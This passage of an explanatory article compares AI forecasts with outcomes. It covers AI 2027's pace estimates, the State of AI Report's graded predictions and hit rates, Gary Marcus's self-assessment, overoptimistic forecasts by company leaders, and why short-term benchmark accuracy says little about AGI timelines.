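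The single figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. Some individual grades are just as sensitive to the choice of comparison. METR's time horizon was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of one version of the group's forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace of the version on the group's original chart, which contained an error.

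By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's pace. They had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the rise does not prove that events had sped up. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in its prediction of public attention to AI, which had hardly changed in the survey they used. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

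The comparison changed again in November, when METR estimated faster progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if the estimate is right, AI is speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The scenario can therefore be too slow on some measures and too fast on others. It now looks too slow on the automation of research, which its authors care about most.

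### State of AI's predictions

The annual *State of AI Report* ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if the partly right predictions get half credit. Of the latest ten, from 2025, two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses.

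A hit rate is a weaker measure than a Brier score because it ignores how likely each event was. Someone who predicts ten things that nearly always happen will have a higher hit rate than someone who predicts ten unlikely things and gets four right. The State of AI Report makes this point to defend its own record, since most of its predictions are for unusual events.

The report's predictions about industry did best, scoring 75% with half credit. Among the larger groups, research came next at 63%, while predictions about geopolitics and investment scored 38%. Several of the missed predictions had only the timing wrong. In 2018, for instance, the report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

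*AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the State of AI Report's own past predictions, sometimes generously. One prediction marked as a hit was that small models would match the best image-recognition system with a tenth of its parameters. The model cited as evidence had about a fifth as many parameters and scored 89.5%, against 90.9% for the best system. Another hit was the prediction that a large AI company would buy a maker of chips for running AI models. According to a note, the report later broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although its grading rules say that the original wording never changes. Counting both as misses would lower the success rate from 48% to 45%.

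One of the nine predictions for 2027 is just "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), sorts the nine by how easily anyone could check them and classes only this one as impossible. Two people could look at the same systems a year from now and disagree about whether they are AGI, and neither could prove the other wrong. Lee also gives the defense that the line is more of an anniversary slogan than a measurement, and that the choice of definition largely decides the date. The effect of the definition on the date is a good reason to publish two definitions with a date for each, since a prediction with no definition cannot add to the report's record.

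Marcus, a skeptic, also graded his own forecasts. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The 17 included predictions that language models would remain unreliable and that few AI companies would make a profit. Marcus and Todd reviewed overlapping periods but reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether AI had disappointed. Both can be mostly right about their own predictions, because Marcus predicted that shortcomings would persist and Todd mostly predicted that scores would rise.

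### Forecasts that were too early

Forecasters have also expected too much. AI Digest's participants and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI could not fully explain why scores stopped near 80%, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The State of AI Report predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI shopping agents by 2026, but found no evidence that any had.

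The most famous examples come from company leaders. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a hostile blog post, says that Elon Musk has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years. It adds that Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code became a claim about code at Anthropic after the deadline passed. Musk's forecasts do not fit Todd's rule of thumb, because a one-year forecast that is still unmet after more than three years is late by more than a factor of three.

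Even if the rule works for short forecasts, it allows a wide range of dates for longer ones. In January 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by the end of 2027, which was then nearly three years away. Allowing up to three times as long extends the range to late 2033.

Most forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. Predicting no large change is usually safe, as the simple formula in the 2022 tournament showed. Some forecasters expected little from AI, so they were right about the economy but wrong about the technology. Others, like Todd, expected rapid technical progress and a slow economic response, and have been right about both.

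### From test scores to AGI dates

AI Digest's participants were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project calls it naive to conclude from this that HLMI is on track for 2030. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy over one year therefore gives no reason to prefer the earlier date.

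People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Such disagreements are hard to settle because even a perfect forecast of RE-Bench scores would not show when AI can do real AI research. RE-Bench problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

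The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurately participants in the 2022 tournament answered the 38 resolved questions and how they estimated long-term dangers. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters will receive a Brier score of 0.98 and experts 0.83. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01.
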